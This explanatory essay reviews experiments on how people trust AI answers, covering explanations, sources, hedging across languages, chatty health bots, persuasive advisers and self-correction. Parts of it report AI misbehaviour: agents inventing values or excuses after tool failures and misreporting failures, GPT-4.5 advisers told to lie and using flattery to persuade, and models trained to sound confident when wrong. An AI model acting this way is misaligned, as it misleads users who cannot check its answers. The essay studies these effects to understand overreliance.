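Kim and colleagues preregistered the design and analysis of their larger experiment. They gave 308 American adults eight two-choice questions each, and showed a prepared response to each question from an imaginary AI called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants never learned whether an answer had been right, and everyone received the same payment however well they did.

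The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. As a result, Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones, and participants who saw only an answer agreed with the wrong ones more often.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Sensitivity, d′ | Bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
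| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are only rough estimates because they apply the signal detection formulas to the group's percentages. A higher d′ means participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a more negative c means they were more inclined to agree with everything.

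Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with Theta. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. That second increase would be weak evidence on its own, but when sources were present, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by almost 9 points.

Sources mainly improved people's judgment. When answers came without an explanation, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. Kim and colleagues found strong evidence that the effect on agreement differed between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). The fall for wrong answers is better supported than the rise for right answers, which was not significant by itself.

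The explanations were a poor guide to whether an answer was right, which isn't surprising given how the researchers made them. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a fluent case for both. When participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer, explained answers without sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

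Many people also mistake such a paragraph for a record of how the AI reached its answer. At least nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study saw ChatGPT's responses this way to some extent. An employee who reads three sentences about certificates may assume that the assistant examined the laptop.

Whether sources alone are the best choice depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants gave the correct answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone, 51.5% with both sources and explanations, and 47.7% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had agreed with it at the same rates, sources alone would have produced the lowest score, at about 69%, compared with about 72% for explanations alone and 74% for both. Someone who agreed every time would have scored 90%. With an assistant that accurate, making people more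 likely to agree raises their average score, but it also makes them more likely to accept the rare wrong answer, which matters most when a mistake would do serious harm.

### One question in four versions

One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The correct answer is no, because Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent has about 430 or 440 million.

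When Theta gave the wrong answer and nothing else, participants could rely only on their own sense of how big Brazil is. The version with sources linked to three pages about population, including Wikipedia's list of South American countries by population. A participant who opened that list could compare Brazil with the rest of the continent.

The version with an explanation described Brazil's 213 million people as "a significant majority" of about 430 million. Two-thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, so anyone who did the arithmetic could reject the answer without opening a link. One participant wrote back, "213 isn't two thirds of 430." The version with both features gave people two ways to find the mistake. Theta's explanation for the right answer used nearly the same figures but gave the correct percentage, 48%.

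Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. Another claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Contradictions seem to help people reject wrong answers, but participants still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

The effect of the contradictions is less certain than the effects of explanations and sources, because the researchers didn't add contradictions at random. ChatGPT produced them for three questions, and people might have doubted the wrong answers to those questions even without the contradictions. People agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, and the rate was three or four points lower for wrong answers with contradictory explanations. That difference could easily be due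 to chance, although Kim and colleagues write that contradictory explanations led to less over-reliance than no explanation.

Most wrong explanations contained no such clue. When Theta wrongly answered that a cockroach went into space before a moon jellyfish, it named a Soviet satellite and gave an exact date in 1961. Nothing in the explanation conflicted with the answer, so a reader needed outside information to catch the mistake.

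At least one of the researchers' own answers was also doubtful. They counted as correct the claim that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, although Theta's explanation for that answer included the caveat that the components might not really be moving parts. Some participants they counted as over-relying on Theta may have had a stricter definition of a moving part.

### Why real sources helped and bad links still raised trust

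Li and Aral found that links made people trust AI answers slightly more, and that it made little difference if the links were broken or irrelevant. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer mistakes when answers had links.

Li and Aral kept the text of each answer the same and changed one of its links, whereas Kim and colleagues changed whether the answer was right and used only links to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. A reader can use a working link to a population table to find out that an answer about Brazil is wrong, but can't check the answer with a dead link.

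Li and Aral collected ratings, while Kim and colleagues also recorded which answers people chose. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised the rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but agreement with the answer fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. From the ratings alone, researchers might have concluded that sources made wrong answers more persuasive.

Li and Aral's answers were also full paragraphs, so the comparison closest to theirs is between explained answers with and without sources. Adding sources raised the justification rating of right answers from 5.52 to 5.99 but barely changed the rating of wrong answers (5.51 to 5.44). Most of the answers Li and Aral used had no known error, so a small rise in trust is about what we would expect from these ratings.

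Participants could open the links in both experiments, so access doesn't explain the difference. But Kim and colleagues' participants had more reason to open them, because they had to answer a question and could not search elsewhere, while participants in the other experiment only had to rate a text.

Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants opened sources about as often when Theta's answer was right as when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5% when there were no sources to open.

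A little under half of the overall improvement on wrong answers therefore came from cases in which nobody opened a link. This split is only suggestive, because participants chose whether to click. Those who didn't click could still see the web addresses, which sometimes contained a clue. After Theta wrongly claimed that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans, someone objected that "None of those sources talk about gorillas". The addresses alone could have suggested this, since one was for a page about hairs on a human head.

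Neither experiment tested whether users would act on a wrong answer that came with a broken link, the combination most likely to mislead them. An assistant that invents a fact may also invent the source for it. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links could make such an answer look more trustworthy, and their results give no reason to expect the links to help users reject it.

### What people hear when an assistant sounds sure

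Confident wording could help users if an assistant used it mainly when it was right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, Claude and LLaMA, did this. When the researchers didn't ask for confidence or doubt, only about 5% of the answers expressed either. When they did ask, the models used phrases like "I'm confident" more often than ones like "I'm not sure".

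The models' wording was a weak guide to whether their answers were correct. On four-option questions, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the doubtful ones. Someone who relied only on the confident answers would still have been wrong 47% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to how companies train models. People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. In the comparisons the researchers examined, people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such choices can learn to sound sure without becoming more accurate.

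To test how users read the wording, the researchers had 25 participants play the same kind of trivia game as in *REL-A.I.*, in which people see only the opening of an answer. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain or used a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it sounded doubtful. They apparently took the absence of doubt as confidence, much as someone might assume an unflagged link is safe. This matters more than the effect of "I'm certain" because most of the models' ordinary answers were plain statements.

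In another version of the game, participants saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether the AI had been right. For some, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and then used confident wording only when it was right. Their scores stayed lower even after the wording became reliable. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

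The error rates come from older models, and current ones answer far more questions correctly. How people read unhedged statements may have changed less. If so, users' reliance on a better assistant is more often justified, but its occasional mistakes will still look like its correct answers unless it expresses doubt where it is likely to be wrong.

### The same hedge in different languages

A hedge is a phrase such as "I think" or "maybe" that signals doubt. How much doubt it signals depends on how often people use it when they are certain. English and French speakers tend to use moderately confident phrases, while Japanese speakers commonly hedge even ordinary statements.

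In a made-up example, two speakers each make 100 statements and are sure of 80 of them. The first speaker hedges 4 of the sure statements and 16 of the unsure ones, so when this speaker hedges, they are unsure 80% of the time (16 of 20 hedges). The second speaker hedges out of habit, on 40 of the sure statements and 18 of the unsure ones, so when they hedge, they are unsure only 31% of the time (18 of 58 hedges). A listener can sensibly treat "I think" as a warning from the first speaker and mostly ignore it from the second.

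Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, looked for this difference with the trivia game. They recruited 135 people who spoke English and another language, 45 each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Because the same people played in both languages, a difference between the languages can't be due to one group being more trusting.

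Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Reliance in French and German did not differ significantly from English. A company that tested its assistant's cautious wording only on English speakers could therefore overestimate how well a translation would protect Japanese users.

However, participants also relied more on Japanese answers that sounded certain, which a habit of ignoring hedges can't explain. Confident phrases may stand out more to Japanese readers because they are less common, or these participants may have been more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese for another reason. The researchers used only five strong and five weak phrases per language, so an unusual phrase could have affected the results.

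Rathi and colleagues then combined people's reliance with the mistakes the models made on a separate test. These are the figures for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both together | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

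The last row is the product of the first two rows. It estimates how often someone who sees a confident answer will rely on it and be wrong. By this measure, the risk is about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

The measure leaves out how often an assistant sounds confident in each language. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers and was only moderately confident in some of the rest, so at most 41% were confident. People would therefore rely on a confident mistake in at most about 5% of all Japanese answers, compared with about 3% of all English answers, 42% of which were confident. Neither figure includes the hedged wrong answers that people would also rely on.

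Japanese users also may not gain much by taking the hedges more seriously, since doing so helps only if hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used confident wording, and the two Llama models showed no significant difference.

### A friendly assistant with false health advice

How an assistant converses can also affect how trustworthy it seems. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list of samples and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and much less so with others.

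Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the answer. One group had no means of checking. Another saw a small icon with a warning that the information might be incorrect. A third could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click it before they could continue. The two styles and four checking conditions made eight groups, with about 60 people in each if the groups were equal in size.

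McVerry (2026) reports in a Penn State article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that people who talked to a more conversational assistant found its false information more credible. A warning icon alone did not lower their trust, but using a verification button did. Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option.

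That is far more checking than in ordinary Google searches, where people opened an AI Overview's sources on about 1% of visits. The button sat beside a single health answer in what participants thought was a product test, and one click gave them a verdict without having to search for evidence. The study shows that many people will use a convenient check the first time they see it, but not whether they would still use it after a hundred answers.

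People who chose to click may have already doubted the answer, so their lower trust doesn't prove that checking reduced it. The group that had to click provides a fairer test, because it included people who believed the answer as well as people who doubted it.

Liao and Sundar explain the effect of conversation through what they call the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine is mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Someone using it might hesitate to take a machine's advice about cancer. A chatty assistant seems less like a machine, so this assumption is less likely to come to mind and the person trusts the advice more.

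To test this account, the researchers examined whether the more conversational of the two styles reduced these negative beliefs about machines, and whether people who held the beliefs less strongly trusted the assistant more. Because the researchers controlled the style, the experiment gives good evidence that style affects beliefs. The evidence linking beliefs to trust is weaker, since they did not control what people believed. People who liked the assistant for some other reason could have both trusted it more and thought it less mechanical.

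The assistant's information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones. Participants also rated credibility but made no decisions about treatment. Someone can find a claim about ginger fairly credible without giving up chemotherapy.

### When tone matters less

In another experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, even when they could search the web. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes 551 open-ended conversations that 254 people held with chatbots. Many tested the chatbot's reliability with trick questions. Their trust rose whether or not they found a problem, and the researchers suggest that a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations all reassured them. People who test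 an assistant casually may therefore trust it more without learning much about where it fails.

Tone had little effect in *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). They showed 115 people 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice about chest pain, a rash, a headache, heartburn or a child's fever. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative. Their trust depended mostly on whether the advice was accurate, and was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when it was inaccurate. Still, 36% thought the inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance was accurate, compared with 11% for the inaccurate advice about heartburn.

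The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment. The researchers did not vary tone and accuracy independently, no doctor checked which advice was accurate, and participants only reported what they would do. A plausible reason its results differ so much from those of the trivia games is that Denecke and Gabarron's participants read whole answers about familiar complaints and could use what they knew about heartburn. In the games that measured how people read an AI's wording, players saw only "I'm certain it's". An employee who knows nothing about certificates is closer to the trivia player, even with the whole message on the screen.

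## Advice from an assistant that is repeatedly wrong

A user who can't judge a message may still be able to judge the assistant by its record. An employee whose assistant has given four wrong explanations for a locked folder has good reason to doubt the fifth, even if they know nothing about certificates, but they first have to find out that the other four were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how much this matters.

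### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One puzzle described sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). The researchers had chosen puzzles that people often get wrong, and students got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

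Each participant then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser by typed message, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. They randomly assigned each participant to a group in which the adviser defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In every group it agreed with the participant's answer twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. After each conversation, participants answered the puzzle again. Some then saw the correct answer as outside feedback, and others did not.

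The fifth conversation tested what participants had learned. The adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted participants as persuaded if they switched answers. This measures participants' reliance directly, although the choice had no consequences for them.

The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all from the psychology student pool at one American university. The fourth had 386 adults recruited online, of whom 263 made decisions and the others acted as human advisers. The table shows how many people an AI adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation, grouped by its record in the first four.

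| Experiment | Outside feedback | Final puzzle | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | One they had confidently got right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | No | One they had confidently got right | 38% | – | 48% |
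| 4 (140 people) | Yes | One they were confident about | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment gives the fairest comparison because the researchers chose at random who got feedback. With feedback, the assistant that had been right persuaded 46 percentage points more people than the one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong persuaded 48% of people and the one that had been right persuaded 38%. That gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that bad advisers are more convincing. But a standard calculation suggests that a good record added at most about 10 percentage points without feedback.

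The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because everyone in the third experiment had answered the final puzzle correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always defended the wrong answer. Feedback helps people recognise a bad assistant, but it can also make them more likely to accept a good assistant's rare mistake. In this experiment, it cut reliance on the previously wrong assistant by 27 points but raised reliance on the previously right one by 29, just as that assistant began to mislead people. Across both groups, people accepted the final falsehood about as often with feedback as without it.

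### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant rise. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, reliance stayed high throughout.

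This pattern can be sensible. Suppose someone expects an assistant to be right 90% of the time. Such an assistant would get four answers in a row right about 66% of the time, so seeing this should barely change the person's opinion. It would get four in a row wrong only once in 10,000 times, so seeing that should change the person's mind completely. Confirmation may still raise trust when trust is not already high, as the gap between 38% and 67% in the third experiment suggests.

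People also suspected more errors than their choices showed. In the second experiment, participants rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 3.0 to the assistant that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong, but the two persuaded them equally often. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. By the fifth conversation, rejecting many of the false answers had not made them any warier of the assistant that gave them.

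Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found something similar when AI advice contradicted a participant's firm belief and hardly changed it. Participants probably saw such advice as an obvious mistake. On the next task, they changed their beliefs in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Most of that difference disappeared after controlling for the person, the round and the advice itself, so even an apparent blunder may do little harm to an assistant's reputation.

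### One-line hints and human advisers

Half the participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line naming A or B as the correct answer. These hints persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, hints from a source that had been right persuaded 25%, and hints from one that had been wrong persuaded 6%. People therefore learned from the adviser's record even when it gave no reasons. Conversation seems to have made both good and bad advisers more persuasive than their records alone did.

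In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of all conversations and human advisers in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the rates were 83% for AI advisers and 50% for human advisers.

The human advisers, though, were other participants rather than experts. They had just answered the same puzzles and then had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Their typical message had 56 characters, while the AI's had 237. A knowledgeable colleague might have done much better. The instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI.

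A good record helped the AI persuade people but did not help the humans. Humans who had been right every time persuaded 51% of people in the final conversation, compared with 45% for those who had been right half the time. People may have given little credit to a human who had defended the right answer with a bad explanation.

### When true answers had an advantage

Jones and colleagues found that arguing with an AI assistant helped protect people from its false claims only if they were already confident. Combining the experiments, they estimated that an AI defending a true answer had an advantage over one defending a false answer of about 1 percentage point when the participant was 50% confident, and about 17 points when the participant was 90% confident. With one-line hints there was no such advantage, perhaps because an answer alone contains no argument to find a flaw in.

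Participants' confidence in their initial answers gave them little protection against wrong advice. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of those answers, and 45% of these confident answers were wrong. People also tend to ask assistants about things they don't know, where correct advice had almost no advantage over wrong advice.

Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. When the AI complimented the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and the AI may have complimented some participants because they already sounded ready to agree, although the analysis adjusted for how participants opened the conversation. GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles.

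People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, a typical difference between participants, was persuaded by the AI about four points less often. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no more resistant than others, just as technical professionals had no visible protection from tampered agents.

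### Students, puzzles and no searching

Jones and colleagues studied the decisions of 934 people, 671 of them psychology students, and tested the effect of removing feedback on students only. Deferring was also unusually reasonable on these puzzles, because someone who would get half the answers right on their own loses nothing on average by following an adviser of unknown quality, and may gain a lot.

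The researchers told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. The experiments therefore measure reliance when people cannot check the advice, whereas many users could at least search the web. The instructions also warned that the adviser might not always be correct and asked people to think critically. Participants were persuaded at high rates despite this warning, which was in effect a static disclaimer.

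Participants also earned nothing extra for being right. Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School tested payment and feedback together. They gave 450 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, and a chatbot that was sometimes confidently wrong. About half the participants learned after each problem whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who had neither feedback nor payment. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more cautious.

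Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to feedback. Payment alone may do little. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the model was usually wrong, and payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% scored by people without the AI.

### When a chatbot corrects itself

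An assistant could supply some of the missing information by admitting its own mistakes. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. Between rounds of small talk, Drew made a false claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Each of three groups later received a correction from a different source: Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

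| Source of the correction | Fall in belief in the false claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

All figures are points on seven-point scales. The three corrections reduced belief about equally, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference of up to about a point. The reported statistics correspond to 102 people, not 120. Participants rated Drew significantly more trustworthy and more expert when it had corrected itself.

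Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction repaired the error without damaging the credibility of the chatbot, Drew. But they didn't measure credibility before the error, and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake. Drew may have lost credibility in all three groups, but less in the group where it corrected itself.

It is also unclear whether Drew deserved the extra trust. The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had shown no ability to detect mistakes. That ability would make a chatbot more useful, and participants reasoned as if Drew had it. One said, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew". Drew's next false claim could have gone uncorrected, and these participants might have been more willing to believe it.

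Users learn from outside feedback that a particular answer was wrong and that the assistant makes mistakes. They need both pieces of information to decide whether to follow its next message. In Sen and Lee's experiment, self-correction was as effective as the other sources at showing users that the answer was wrong, but it lowered their opinion of the assistant less. Sen and Lee tested one error in one session and collected ratings, so they can't show what happens to reliance when a chatbot corrects itself for the fourth time.

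The puzzle experiments accidentally provide some evidence about choices. The AI advisers abandoned the answer they were supposed to defend in 4% of conversations overall, and in 54% of those where they had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough. Among people who had started out disagreeing, 8% chose the adviser's assigned answer after it backed down, compared with 71% when it did not. An admission can stop people from relying on a claim, although some of these participants had argued the adviser out of its position and would have rejected the claim anyway.

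None of these experiments replaced the on-screen feedback with an admission from the assistant after each wrong answer. Doing so would be the direct test, but it would not cover assistants that don't detect their own errors or those altered by an attacker, which can't be expected to admit theirs.

### Apologies

In Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues' *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people read short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and chose between two apologies at a time. Some apologies said only "I'm sorry" before giving the right answer, some explained the cause of the mistake, and some acknowledged the trouble it might have caused. People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured the sympathetic apology when the chatbot had made a sexist assumption, and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

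In the story about the invented reference, a user called Alice looks it up, finds that it doesn't exist and complains. The chatbot apologises and offers another, and Alice replies, "Yes, that sounds right". The new reference is real, but she hasn't checked it. The study shows which apology people like, but not whether an apology makes them more or less likely to check the next reference.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Participants could see these errors for themselves. After each failure, the robot either carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, or explained the fault and apologised. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged a failure, even vaguely, especially when it had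 misplaced or failed to grasp a piece. For those two faults, the robot also repaired the error when it gave the full explanation, so the explanation alone may not account for the ratings. Repeating the same failure harmed ratings less than making a series of different ones.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), summarizing robot research, reports that apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore people's belief in a robot's ability as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise does more harm than a simpler response. It is probably healthy that people become harder to reassure when a robot keeps failing. But people in those studies knew about the failures, whereas users of a persistently wrong assistant may never learn of them.

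### Refusals and failure notices

An assistant can avoid some errors by declining to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 responses from an AI that never, occasionally or often refused. They were most satisfied with true answers, then with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals, yet they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were rare.

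Refusals ought to make an assistant's other answers more believable. If an assistant knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the rest, refusing those 20 would raise the share of its answers that are right from 80% to 100%. But participants rated the refusing systems' answers no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. They had some reason to, because the refusing systems in the experiment also gave invented answers. The results don't show whether people would have acted on any of these answers.

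*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of assistants that decline requests on safety grounds, found that users preferred partial compliance, in which the assistant helps with some of the request. For a security question, the assistant could explain what a setting does without claiming to know whether the user's laptop needs it.

A plain failure notice, such as "I could not read the certificate", is more specific than a general warning and gives the user a reason to look elsewhere. There is little controlled evidence on how such notices affect reliance. Nahar and colleagues describe a study in which a simulated customer invented answers to 52% of the questions it had no information about. Users were more likely to get a question wrong when the customer invented an answer, and they accepted the invented answer more than half the time. Blanchard and colleagues list an explicit statement that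 no data exist as one of the cues that have changed people's behaviour, but they think an organisation's assistant is unlikely to make such a statement unprompted.

Agents often don't report that a tool has failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed either stated a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding it in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The main cause was that the tool's response contained no sign of the failure. One extra sentence of instructions cut the dishonest reports to about a tenth. But *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that agents can misreport even a failure that is visible to them. Users therefore can't assume that everything worked just because the agent didn't mention a failure.

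### What links and fixes reveal afterwards

Users often get feedback by following a message, even when no researcher provides it, but what they learn depends on the kind of advice.

| Advice | What the user sees afterwards | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Change a line of code | The program runs or fails within seconds | Whether that error is gone |
| Open a source | The page loads or doesn't | Whether the page exists, but not whether it supports the answer |
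| Buy from a linked shop | The order arrives or doesn't, perhaps weeks later | Whether the shop was genuine, after the user has paid |
| Open a firewall port | Files transfer | Whether the connection works, but not whether it is safe |
| Turn off the screen lock | The laptop is more convenient | Nothing about the risk |

A student fixing a program is most like the people who received feedback after every puzzle, because the student can see whether each fix works. If the assistant suggests four fixes and the program still fails, the student has good reason to stop following its advice. But running the program tests only part of that advice. Code that runs can still send money to a thief, as the developer who used a fake cryptocurrency service discovered.

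With security settings, feedback can be worse than none. If an employee opens two ports on an assistant's advice and then transfers a file successfully, the advice seems to have been correct. The participants who set up a laptop with a misleading chatbot were in a similar position. If people assume advice was right because the task succeeded, they may count harmful advice as one of the assistant's successes.

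An assistant's record of real successes could also mislead people. Suppose an assistant correctly fixes ten spreadsheet formulas, and the employee sees each one work. It then recommends turning off drive encryption. The ten successes are good evidence that it can fix formulas but weak evidence that its encryption advice is sound, and the employee may not notice the difference. This worry is reasonable because Jones and colleagues found that confirmed successes made a false claim more persuasive. But they used similar puzzles throughout, so their results can't show how far trust carries over from one kind of task to another.

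An employer could supply the feedback that a setting doesn't give. Software that checks the laptop that evening could notify the employee that the two ports are exposed and that the assistant's advice was wrong. If the software closed the ports without notifying the employee, the laptop would be safe, but the employee would have no reason to doubt the assistant's next suggestion.
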